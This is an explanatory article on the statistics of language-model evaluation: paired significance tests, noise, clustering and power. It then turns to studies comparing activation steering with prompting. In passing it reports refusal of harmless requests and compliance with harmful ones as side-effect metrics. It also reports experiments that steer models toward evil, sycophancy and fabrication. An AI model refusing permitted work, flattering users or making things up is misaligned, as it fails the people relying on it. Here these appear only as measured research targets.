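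When Gupta and Gupta divided by a fixed set of questions instead, one estimated effect quadrupled, from −0.040 to −0.162. They recommend choosing the set of questions before the intervention and reporting the share of undecided outputs separately. Without that share, a fixed denominator would make it hard to tell a model that follows its memory from one that rambles.

Filtering can still be useful as an additional check. Wang and colleagues steered a model that generates DNA sequences so that the resulting proteins would contain more helices, a common structural element. Across all 900 sequences, the predicted helix content rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, a gain of 12.8 percentage points. The gain was 13.3 points among sequences with reasonably confident structure predictions and 11.3 points under a stricter threshold, so low-confidence structures don't seem to explain the result. They also tracked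 the share of sequences with a valid protein-coding region. This share dropped sharply at high steering strengths even as the apparent helix content kept rising, so they chose a lower strength.

The set of items can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Singh found that some published comparisons had tested the original and compressed models on different questions, which readers who saw only the two averages would not notice. Even when the questions are the same, the software that extracts answers from the text can greatly affect the score. Changing this software's rules raised one model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output. An intervention that only teaches a model to format its answers properly could therefore appear to make it much more capable.

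### When the mean is the right summary

The mean is still the right summary when only the total number of mistakes matters. If a company answers a million questions a month, all mistakes are equally bad, and the test questions resemble the ones customers ask, then it can use the mean to estimate how many mistakes to expect. It makes no difference whether an intervention fixed 14 answers and broke none or fixed 16 and broke 2. Dutta and colleagues likewise accept that accuracy alone may be enough if the test closely matches the task the model will do.

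An average should include extreme results if they have real consequences. The interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of results, works well for describing typical performance on Atari games, because an extreme score on one game, such as 50 on James Bond, doesn't help with any other game. It would be misleading for a trading system's profits, because one disastrous day can lose more money than all the ordinary days earn.

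If broken answers cost more than fixed ones gain, a weighted total is better:

value = gain per fixed answer × number fixed − cost per broken answer × number broken

When people already rely on a product, breaking a right answer may well do more harm than fixing a wrong one does good, since they may have stopped checking the answers that used to be right. If it does even slightly more harm, Gupta and Gupta's steering is better at strength 20 than at strength 25, though the mean effect is the same at both.

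The mean over all items can also understate the value of an intervention that users can apply selectively. A vector that helps on half of the questions and does equal harm on the other half has an average effect of zero, but it is useful to someone who can tell the two halves apart in advance. Wang and colleagues' system does something similar, using a small classifier to leave the model unchanged on prompts classified as asking for a plain fact. The mean to report is then that of the whole system, including the prompts the classifier gets wrong.

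## How does a paired comparison separate an effect from noise?

Counting fixed and broken answers also helps tell a real improvement from luck. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and 720 after an intervention. On another 1,000 questions of the same kind, the model might have gained 35 answers or lost 5. We need the standard error, the typical size of this random variation, to judge whether the 20 extra answers reflect a real improvement.

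### The paired standard error

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. Let A and B be the scores of the unchanged and changed models on a question (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The variance of each score is p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy, so A has variance 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and B has variance 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016.

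Someone who knows only the two totals has to treat them as independent and add the variances:

unpaired standard error = √[(Var(A) + Var(B)) / n] = √(0.4116 / 1,000) = 2.03 percentage points

The z-score is the effect divided by its standard error, here 2/2.03 = 0.99. By convention, an effect is statistically significant if its z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5% of the time when there is no effect. This gain could easily be luck.

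But both versions of the model answered the same questions, so we can use the paired difference D = B − A. It is 1 for a fixed answer, −1 for a broken one and 0 for the rest. Its standard error is

paired standard error = √[Var(D) / n], where Var(D) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the two versions tend to get the same questions right. The more they agree, the more it shrinks the standard error. With f fixed and b broken answers, we can calculate the variance directly:

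Var(D) = (f + b)/n − ((f − b)/n)²

The gain of 20 answers could come from 40 fixed and 20 broken, or from 150 fixed and 130 broken:

| | Unpaired | 40 fixed, 20 broken | 150 fixed, 130 broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | ignored | 0.176 | 0.066 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.412 | 0.060 | 0.280 |
| Standard error, in points | 2.03 | 0.77 | 1.67 |
| z-score | 0.99 | 2.59 | 1.20 |
| 95% confidence interval, in points | −2.0 to 6.0 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −1.3 to 5.3 |

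If the intervention fixes 40 wrong answers and breaks 20 right ones, the gain is probably real. If it fixes 150 and breaks 130, the net gain is still 20, but we can't tell whether it is real. Both versions are right on 680 questions in the first case and 570 in the second. Two unrelated models with these accuracies would both be right on about 504, and pairing would then make no difference.

Pairing takes no extra computing, but it requires the result for each question, so a reader who has only the two published totals can't do it.

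### McNemar's test and the sign test

McNemar's test uses only the answers that changed. If the intervention had no overall effect, each changed answer would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like the toss of a coin. The z-score is then

z = (f − b) / √(f + b)

This gives 20/√60 = 2.58 and 20/√280 = 1.20, almost the same as before. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if fixes and breaks are equally likely. It is 0.010 for 40 against 20, and 0.23 for 150 against 130.

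For small counts, calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly is better. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items, 8 fixes and 1 break. Nine coin tosses have 512 equally likely outcomes, of which one has no breaks and nine have exactly one. The p-value is therefore 2 × 10/512 = 0.039, where the 2 accounts for equally uneven splits in the other direction. In our example, the exact p-values are 0.013 and 0.26.

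This exact version is called the sign test. It counts how many items improved and how many got worse, and ignores the size of each change. This loses no information when answers are either right or wrong, but with graded scores the test can miss a few very large losses, as with the count of managers' corrections that improved a forecast. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that the sign test, the paired standard error and the bootstrap (drawing new sets of questions at random from the existing ones) give practically the same result on right-or-wrong questions when enough answers change.

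For Gupta and Gupta's steering results, the p-value is 0.0001 at strength 20 (14 fixed, none broken) and 0.001 at strength 25 (16 fixed, 2 broken), so chance alone would very rarely produce either result. The p-value for the random vector (2 fixed, 4 broken) is 0.69. Each test compares a steered model with the unsteered one, so these tests don't show whether the two strengths differ.

The choice of test rarely matters unless the p-value is close to the significance threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two models that differ by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions. The p-value is 0.049 with the normal approximation and 0.054 with the exact test, so only the first is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The two values are too similar to justify calling the gap real in one case and not in the other.

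### Question noise and answer noise

A language model usually picks its words at random, so it may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The score therefore contains two kinds of noise. Question noise comes from which questions are in the test, and answer noise from which answers the model happened to give. Their variances add up:

Var(D) = question variance + answer variance

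Asking each question K times and averaging the scores divides the answer variance by K but leaves the question variance unchanged. Suppose that in the case with 150 questions fixed and 130 broken, the total variance of 0.28 consists of 0.24 answer variance and 0.04 question variance. If the researchers ask each question ten times and the gain is still 2 points, the total variance falls to 0.024 + 0.04 = 0.064. The standard error falls from 1.67 to 0.80 points, and the z-score rises from 1.2 to 2.5.

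Ten times as many questions would help more, because that divides both variances by ten. But writing good questions takes much more work than running the model again.

Miller describes another way to remove answer noise. If the model answers without reasoning first, researchers can use the probability of the right answer as the score. But Miller advises against lowering the temperature, which makes the model favor its most probable words. For example, on a true-or-false test where the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the question variance at normal temperature is 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so the answer variance falls to 0 but the question variance rises to 1/4. The total variance for a single attempt is 1/4 either way, but at temperature zero, averaging repeated attempts can't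 reduce it.

### How small a difference can a test detect?

Wang measured both kinds of noise on many tests by comparing every model with every other model, using millions of answers to individual questions. For most tests, the paired standard error with one answer per question was close to the standard error of a single model's score:

paired standard error ≈ √[p(1 − p) / n]

For our 1,000 questions, this rule of thumb gives 1.45 points, which corresponds to about 210 changed answers. The rule is useful for judging results published without individual answers. Exceptions include multiple-choice tests on which models do little better than guessing, and comparisons between very similar systems that reuse the same answers, where the noise can be much lower. When the individual answers are available, it is better to calculate the standard error from them.

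Wang also found that answer noise was typically larger than question noise in paired comparisons, so averaging can help a lot. HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 problems. For models that solve about half of them, the smallest statistically significant difference is roughly:

| | One answer per problem | Many answers per problem, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
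| Paired | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

Wang used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software tasks, to compare two training runs that started from the same model. One run scored higher throughout training, but an unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. With pairing, the z-score was 1.7. It rose to 3.5 when Wang also averaged each task's results over five consecutive saved versions of the model. The averaged result describes a stretch of training rather than one version of the model.

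With enough answers, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. If one model has a 60% chance of getting each question right and another has a 61% chance, enough answers will show that the second is better, but someone still has to decide whether a 1-point difference matters.

### Why rerunning the same test isn't enough

Researchers sometimes run a test several times and report how much the total score varied. This measures only answer noise, because every run uses the same questions.

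Wang illustrates the problem with 100 true-or-false questions. One model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Each gives the same answers on every run, so rerunning them would not show how uncertain the gap of 2 is. On a fresh set of 100 questions, each model's score would typically move by about 5.

If only these particular questions matter, as in a driving test with a published list of questions, answer noise is the only uncertainty we need to measure. Otherwise, the variation between runs understates the uncertainty. It is also an inefficient measure of answer noise. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual answers.

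Rerunning the unchanged model shows how many answers change without any intervention. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the same untrained model twice on 200 mathematics problems, always taking its most probable next token. Six answers changed from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong. Most of these changes came from processing many requests at once. When they sent requests one at a time, the share of answers that changed fell from 8% to 2%.

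In a paired test, 9 newly wrong answers against 6 newly right ones is nowhere near significant. But the nine wrong answers also can't be attributed individually to training, since there was no training. At the same rate, rerunning our unchanged model on 1,000 questions would change about 75 answers, more than the 60 that changed in the case with 40 fixed and 20 broken. The net gain in that case could still be real, but we couldn't blame the 20 broken answers on the intervention. Xu and colleagues instead used 128 attempts at each problem to estimate how often the model solved it. By that measure, only one of the 200 problems changed.

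### Questions that belong together

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. A reading test may have many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads one passage may get all the questions about it wrong.

To allow for this, Miller recommends clustered standard errors. For a paired comparison, researchers subtract the average difference from each question's difference, add up the results within each passage, and only then square them:

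clustered standard error = (1/n) × √[Σ over passages (Σ over questions (D − average D))²]

If differences within a passage tend to go in the same direction, adding them before squaring makes the standard error larger. For single models' scores on three real tests, Miller found that clustered standard errors were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large as ordinary ones. The largest increase was on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A standard error 3.05 times as large means that those questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones.

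If each passage has m questions and the differences within a passage have a correlation of ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If our 1,000 questions come from 100 passages with 10 questions each, and ρ is only 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large. The z-score for 40 fixed and 20 broken questions then falls from 2.59 to 1.88, which is no longer significant.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much the number of sources matters. The study used GSM-Symbolic, a test that turns school mathematics problems into templates and varies the details to produce many versions of each. When Qiu scored one model on 100 problems, each from a different template, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems were instead 10 versions of each of 10 templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. With that second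 set, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

Methods that estimate clustering from the test itself work poorly when there are few clusters. With 10 templates, resampling whole templates gave intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time. With software tasks from a single code repository, the intervals contained it 0% of the time, because one repository can't show how repositories differ. Qiu recommends estimating the correlation from earlier results on the same test, and found that results from three other systems were nearly as useful as results from ten. These figures are for one model's score. In a paired comparison, some of the variation cancels out if both versions do well on the same templates.

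It isn't always clear how to cluster the questions. Kotawala compared neighboring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Four of the nine gaps were too small for the test to detect reliably. That number rose to six when Kotawala treated each subject as a cluster, and other groupings gave five to nine. Clustering by subject makes sense if we want to know whether one model would also be better on new subjects, but it is too pessimistic if we care only about these 14.

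### Small tests

The z-scores above also rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values roughly follow a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against relying on the theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In its simulations with 100 questions, 95% confidence intervals for a single model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The intervals were worse with fewer questions, and the same problem appeared in paired and clustered comparisons. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero.

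For a single accuracy score, they recommend the Wilson interval, which never has zero width, or a Bayesian interval. For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. They deliberately don't specify how many questions are enough to make the normal approximation safe.

In a paired comparison, the number of changed answers may matter more than the number of questions. Suppose an intervention fixes five of 1,000 answers and breaks none. The exact p-value is 0.0625, the probability that five fair coin tosses all land on the same side. That is above the usual 0.05 threshold, even though the z-score of 2.24 looks significant.

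At least six changes are therefore needed for significance, even if all of them are improvements. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) applies this to a test with 60 tasks, where no gain below 10 percentage points can be significant. An intervention that truly fixes 5% of tasks and breaks none would produce a significant result only 7.9% of the time. A finding of "no significant improvement" in a study of this size is therefore very weak evidence that the intervention didn't help.

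### How many questions are enough?

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. To detect a true difference δ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a paired test needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(D) / δ²

To detect a gain of 2 points in our example, we would need about 1,170 questions if the variance matches the case with 40 fixed and 20 broken, and 5,490 if it matches the case with 150 fixed and 130 broken. An unpaired comparison would need 8,080. Researchers should choose δ, the smallest effect they would care about, before they see the results, and take the variance from earlier runs.

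Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969. The correlation assumed in the example actually gives a variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 it uses, so the answer should be 727. But the example also assumes no noise in the answers, which would raise the number, so 1,000 is still a reasonable minimum.

Kotawala applied the formula to 40 comparisons between five open models on four tests. In the median comparison, pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15. Even so, the tests were too small to reliably detect 11 of the 40 gaps, including all seven gaps of 2 points or less. They were large enough for every gap above 5 points.

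Kotawala also warns about misusing common sample-size calculators, some of which return the number of questions for one of two separate groups. Multiplying that number by 1 minus the correlation to adjust for pairing gives only half the questions needed. In one example, the result was 515 instead of 1,028.

### Training seeds

A paired test on one trained model is evidence about that model, not necessarily about the training method. A random seed determines choices made during training, such as the order of the examples, so the same method produces a different model with another seed.

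Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, trained the same small network 100,000 times on each of seven language tasks, such as finding names in text, and compared the resulting models in pairs as if they came from two methods. A significance test should have found a difference in about 5% of comparisons, but it found one in 11% to 34%, depending on the task. Picking the best of 50 models on separate data before each comparison lowered the range only slightly, to between 9% and 29%. The test itself worked properly, because many of the models really did differ, but the method couldn't explain those differences because it was the same for both models.

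Solving this problem requires more training runs rather than more questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one of their Greek models with three seeds and got average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured by changing the data or training recipe and comparing single runs. They estimated that they would need about 11 runs of each version to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. Three runs give only a rough idea of the variation, so these estimates could be far off.

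Seeds don't always matter this much. Wang compared models trained with different seeds and found more significant differences than chance would produce on one test, but fewer on another. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), seeds and test items contributed about equally to the noise. Paired comparisons on the same items distinguished several of the fine-tuned models on two measures of text quality, chrF++ and BLEU. When the study also accounted for variation between seeds, the differences between models were still clear on BLEU but not on chrF++.

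Researchers usually build a steering vector from a sample of prompts, so although it has no training seed, a different sample would give a somewhat different vector. To draw conclusions about the steering method, they would need to build vectors from several samples.

### What pairing can't repair

A paired test shows whether a score changed by more than chance would explain, but not whether the score measures the right thing. If the 20 extra answers came only from better formatting, the z-score would still be 2.59.

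Pairing doesn't make up for a weak baseline. To find out whether a steering vector is better than a good prompt, researchers should run a paired test comparing the steered model with the prompted model.

The p-value is also misleading if researchers used the test questions to choose the intervention. Suppose a team tries a steering vector at 20 strengths, none of which has any effect. If the results were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one looked significantly better than the unchanged model. In practice, neighboring strengths give similar results, so the chance is lower, but it is still well above the 2.5% for a single strength.

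The team could require stronger evidence for each strength, but this takes more questions. Kotawala calculates that the usual correction for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number needed. It is simpler to choose the strength on one set of questions and run the paired test on another.

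## Does steering improve a language model?

A steering vector can often make a model do something more often, such as flatter its users or mention baseball. Researchers who also measure the side effects and compare steering with a prompt still have to decide how to combine the measurements, and that choice can change which method ranks first.

### How a steering evaluation works

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, set a pattern that many later studies follow:

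1. Choose a concept, such as baseball, and build a steering vector for it, usually from texts with and without the concept.
2. Steer the model at several strengths while it responds to ordinary instructions, such as "Write a poem".
3. Have another language model, the judge, give each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2: for how clearly the concept appears, for relevance to the instruction, and for fluency.
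4. Pick the strength with the best combined score on half of the instructions, and report the score on the other half.

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the concept score C, the relevance score R and the fluency score F:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

If any of the three is 0, the combined score is 0. Here is how some possible responses would do:

| Response to "Write a poem" | C | R | F | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
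|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled poem about baseball | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Good poem without baseball | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Weak poem that hints at baseball | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slightly clumsy poem about baseball | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.50 |

With the harmonic mean, a method can't make up for gibberish by mentioning baseball a lot. But the unsteered model, which writes a good poem without baseball, also gets 0. If steering turns that poem into the weak one, the harmonic mean rises from 0 to 1 while the arithmetic mean falls from 1.33 to 1. The AxBench score therefore measures how well the model can write about a concept on demand. It is a poor measure of how much steering damaged the model, because the unsteered model already scores close to 0.

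Wu and colleagues found that prompting did best. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, prompting scored 0.731 and a vector made by subtracting average activations scored 0.178. They also tested sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into thousands of features, many of which match a recognizable concept. Strengthening one of these features scored 0.151. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 1.075, the vector 0.322 and the feature 0.191.

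Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this underrated sparse autoencoders. They used labelled forum posts to find better features and chose a separate strength for each feature instead of one for all. Steering with these features then worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights, but still not as well as prompting. They add that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to study a model's internals, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants a certain kind of output, such as poems about baseball.

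### Copying what a prompt does

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, built a steering method that imitates prompting. They ran a model on the same response with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations to see the prompt's effect inside the model. The prompt changes the activations a lot at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. So they trained a small module that sets the steering strength at each token from the activations there.

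A-PSR, the version that works on every layer, scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, beating prompting on both. It scored higher because its outputs expressed the concept more strongly, but their relevance dropped noticeably on Gemma-2-2B.

### What SteerScope adds

Yang and colleagues measured more side effects. They used their own suite, SteerScope, to compare 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Of their 15 metrics, one measures concept expression, three measure how well a method carries over to other languages and how much it depends on its training data, and eleven measure side effects: relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones.

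To combine the eleven, they divide each metric's deterioration by the range of its scale and take a plain average:

composite side effect = (1/11) × Σ (deterioration on metric / range of metric)

A fall of 0.48 in relevance, on a scale from 0 to 2, counts as 0.24. A composite of 0.1 could mean that every metric got worse by a tenth of its range, or that one got worse by its full range and the rest hardly changed. Improvements on some metrics also cancel losses on others.

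A-PSR again beat prompting on the AxBench score. At its best strength, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. But on both models, any steering method that beat prompting on concept expression also had a larger composite side effect.

The table shows changes from the unsteered Gemma-2-2B on English instructions, for 50 concepts. The last column is the change in the arithmetic mean, which is the gain minus the two losses, all divided by 3.

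| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Change in arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | +0.28 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | +0.25 |
| LoReFT (trained) | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | +0.25 |
| Difference in average activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | −0.07 |

A-PSR gains 0.36 points more on the concept than prompting does and loses 0.37 points more on relevance. Prompting is slightly better by the arithmetic mean, which reverses the ranking given by the AxBench score. The last row, for the simple difference vector, shows a sign reversal. This method lowered the arithmetic mean of the three ratings but raised the AxBench score, since Yang and colleagues listed only methods that improved that score by at least 0.1.

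Yang and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on weighting the eleven side effects equally. They drew a million random sets of weights and counted how often prompting stayed undominated, meaning that no other setting had both more concept expression and a smaller composite side effect. With nearly equal weights, prompting was always undominated. With weights drawn evenly from all possibilities, it was undominated in 99.8% of draws on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger one. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, the shares dropped to 89% and 92%. So a user who cares about only one or two side effects may well find a steering method that has more concept expression than prompting and smaller side effects of the kind they care about.

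Prompting is undominated, but that doesn't make it the best method. It doesn't dominate A-PSR either, because A-PSR has the stronger effect. If the prompt's effect is too weak for the job, the result doesn't show which one to use.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose each method's strength on the same prompts they evaluated it on, which may inflate the scores at those strengths. This should favour steering, since A-PSR had 14 strengths to choose from and prompting had one setting, so it can't explain why steering failed to beat prompting. A better objection is that some single-layer methods might have done better at a different layer. They all had to use layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% through the larger one.

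Side effects also grew on unfamiliar inputs. When Yang and colleagues switched the smaller model's instructions from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, most methods still expressed the concept about as strongly, but 11 of 13 reduced relevance more than they had in English. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that their vectors worked on questions from the dataset used to build them, but made no obvious difference on 540 new questions written to resemble real use.

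Even an evaluation with eleven metrics can miss many side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread and often lopsided. For example, steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, even though steering towards the second suppressed the first. The similarity between two behaviours' steering vectors explained at most 23% of these effects, so it is a poor guide to which side effects to test for.

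### Lost accuracy and coherence

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. The tool takes a description such as "be funny", then picks sparse autoencoder features and sets their values automatically. They tried 14 behaviours on 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and asked the models to reason before answering. A judge model rated behaviour and coherence out of 5.

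| | No steering | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 8B, coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Llama 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 70B, coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Llama 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer had the stronger effect, but when it steered the 8B model to be educational, accuracy fell to 24.7%, about what guessing would give. Some of that drop may come from badly formatted answers, because Sprejer and colleagues counted a response without a properly marked answer as wrong.

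They conclude that prompting offers the best overall balance. For the 70B model, the evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the prompt raised the behaviour score by only 0.02 points, and a prompt that barely changes the model's behaviour will also have almost no side effects. It would be more informative to weaken the steering until it changes behaviour only as much as the prompt does, and then compare accuracy.

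### Right answers in the wrong language

A side effect can also cause the rise in the target score. Zhao and colleagues had proposed that language models reason worse in some languages because language-specific activity interferes in the middle layers. Their intervention finds the directions in which activations differ between languages, weakens them in the middle layers and strengthens them again near the output.

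In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tried 37 versions of steering on Qwen2.5-7B, using 250 school mathematics problems in eleven languages. They measured how often responses were correct (accuracy), how often they were in the language of the problem, and how often they were both (joint accuracy).

| | Accuracy | Right language | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
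| Version with the best accuracy | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Version with the best joint accuracy | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

Out of 2,750 responses, the version with the best accuracy gave 81 more correct answers, but 242 fewer that were both correct and in the right language. For example, a student who asked a question in Thai might get a correct solution in a language they can't read.

Punglia and colleagues tested whether switching languages could itself raise accuracy by changing the prompt instead of the activations. They kept the problem in its original language but put the worked examples and the cue for the answer in English or Chinese. With Chinese examples, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 3.4 points while its joint accuracy fell by 58 points. A change of language alone can therefore produce a gain as large as the intervention's, without better reasoning.

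The length limit may also have contributed. Punglia and colleagues cut responses off at 512 tokens in the intervention experiments, and 79% of Telugu responses reached that limit without any intervention. If the same solution takes fewer tokens in English, switching languages could raise accuracy just by letting the model finish.

Twelve of the 37 versions improved accuracy, but only three improved joint accuracy. The best of these three, which removes a single direction, gained 1.6 points. Punglia and colleagues selected and evaluated it on the same problems, and they caution that the gain needs confirmation on new ones. They also don't claim to have refuted Zhao and colleagues, who tuned the steering strength separately for each language and reported gains in both accuracy and language.

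Prompting is again the obvious alternative to steering. One prompt, tested on another model, GLM-Z1, combined English examples with an instruction to answer in the language of the problem. Joint accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.5% with one random seed and fell from 73.8% to 72.0% with another. The prompt kept the model answering in the right language but didn't clearly improve its answers.

### Would a random vector do the same?

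Adding any large vector to a model's activations may change its output, so researchers often compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length.

In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) steered three models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They measured the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged patients who have pneumonia) and recall (the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model flags). A model flags a patient if its score for "Yes" is above a threshold, initially 0.5.

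A pneumonia vector raised MedGemma's F1 score from 0.576 to 0.868, but a vector built only from affirmative and negative phrasings, with no medical content, raised it to 0.873. The unsteered model had scored low mostly because its threshold was unsuitable. When Farina and colleagues used separate images to choose a suitable threshold for each version, the unsteered model scored 0.891 and the one with the pneumonia vector scored 0.885.

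In a second model, CheXOne, all three steering vectors scored within or near the range of 20 random vectors. Only the third model, NV-Reason, clearly improved after calibration, from 0.769 to 0.862 with the pneumonia vector and 0.873 with a vector built from X-rays.

Comparing a steering vector with more random vectors makes it less likely to win by chance. A steering vector that is no better than a random one has a 1 in 2 chance of beating a single random vector, a 1 in 6 chance of beating all of five and a 1 in 21 chance of beating all of 20.

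A random vector can also have an effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one lowered the measure of social content by 6.6 percentage points. A vector meant to increase social content scored 23.7 points higher than the random one, or about 17 points higher than the unsteered model. The 23.7-point gap is better evidence that the vector's direction matters, but a user would notice the 17-point increase.

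Beating random vectors doesn't prove that a steering vector represents the intended concept. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random ones on questions with two answers. The average standardized effect was 4.9 with the original answer labels and zero with the labels reversed. The comparison with random vectors couldn't show that the effect depended on the labels.

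A steering method can still be useful if random vectors also work. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions rarely steer a model at a fixed strength but do much better when the strength adapts to the context, though they still do worse than learned directions on average. The success of random vectors may not matter to a user who only needs the method to work, but it is a bigger problem for a researcher who wants to claim that a learned vector means something.

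### The case for steering

The main practical argument for steering is that you can increase a vector's strength until the effect is strong enough, which you can't do with a prompt. Yang and colleagues consider this steering's remaining advantage over prompting, because it can produce stronger effects. They also found that methods with trained interventions generally had better trade-offs than those that only subtract or analyse activations, so the poor results of simple vectors don't show that steering as a whole works poorly.

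Adjustable strength also makes fairer comparisons possible. Heyman and Vandeputte tuned A-PSR until its responses were as coherent as those from prompting, and then compared how strongly each brought out three undesirable traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. On a scale from 0 to 100, Heyman and Vandeputte report these averages:

| Model | Prompting | A-PSR at equal coherence |
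|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.6 | 83.9 |

A-PSR is ahead on all three, though only clearly on Qwen. The match covers coherence alone, so other side effects may still differ.

Prompting and steering can also be combined. In another experiment, Phi-3-mini followed 72.5% of formatting instructions when they were only in the prompt and 89.8% when Heyman and Vandeputte also steered a single layer, but its coherence fell from 84.6 to 82.2. For Gemma-2-9B, adding steering raised the share of instructions followed from 85.7% to 93.1% and hardly changed coherence.

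Another approach is to set a limit on the damage before choosing how strongly to steer. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose the strength with the largest effect on behaviour, provided that accuracy on three general tests fell by no more than a set limit. To be cautious, Raj compared the limit with the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy. The chosen strength then had to change the behaviour and stay within the limit again on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5% of the interventions passed, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5 points.

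The low pass rate at 1 point probably reflects the imprecision of the tests as much as the effect of steering. Suppose an intervention changes 6% of the answers on a test with 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. The standard error is √(0.06/1,500), or 0.63 points, so the 95% interval extends to 1.2 points below zero, and the intervention would fail at 1 point even though it had no effect on accuracy.

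Raj also compared the chosen vectors with random vectors of the same length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and vectors that disturbed unrelated output as much as the chosen ones did. The chosen vectors had much larger effects than any of these controls. But some interventions that stayed within budget damaged abilities outside the three tests.

### Judge models and small test models

Most of these scores come from judge models. To check their judge, Wu and colleagues had five people each rate 30 steered responses. The correlation was 0.58 between the judge and the people, and 0.57 among the people. The judge is therefore about as reliable as another person, on a task where people often disagree. Averaging over thousands of responses reduces random disagreement, but not any consistent bias the judge has toward one method's style.

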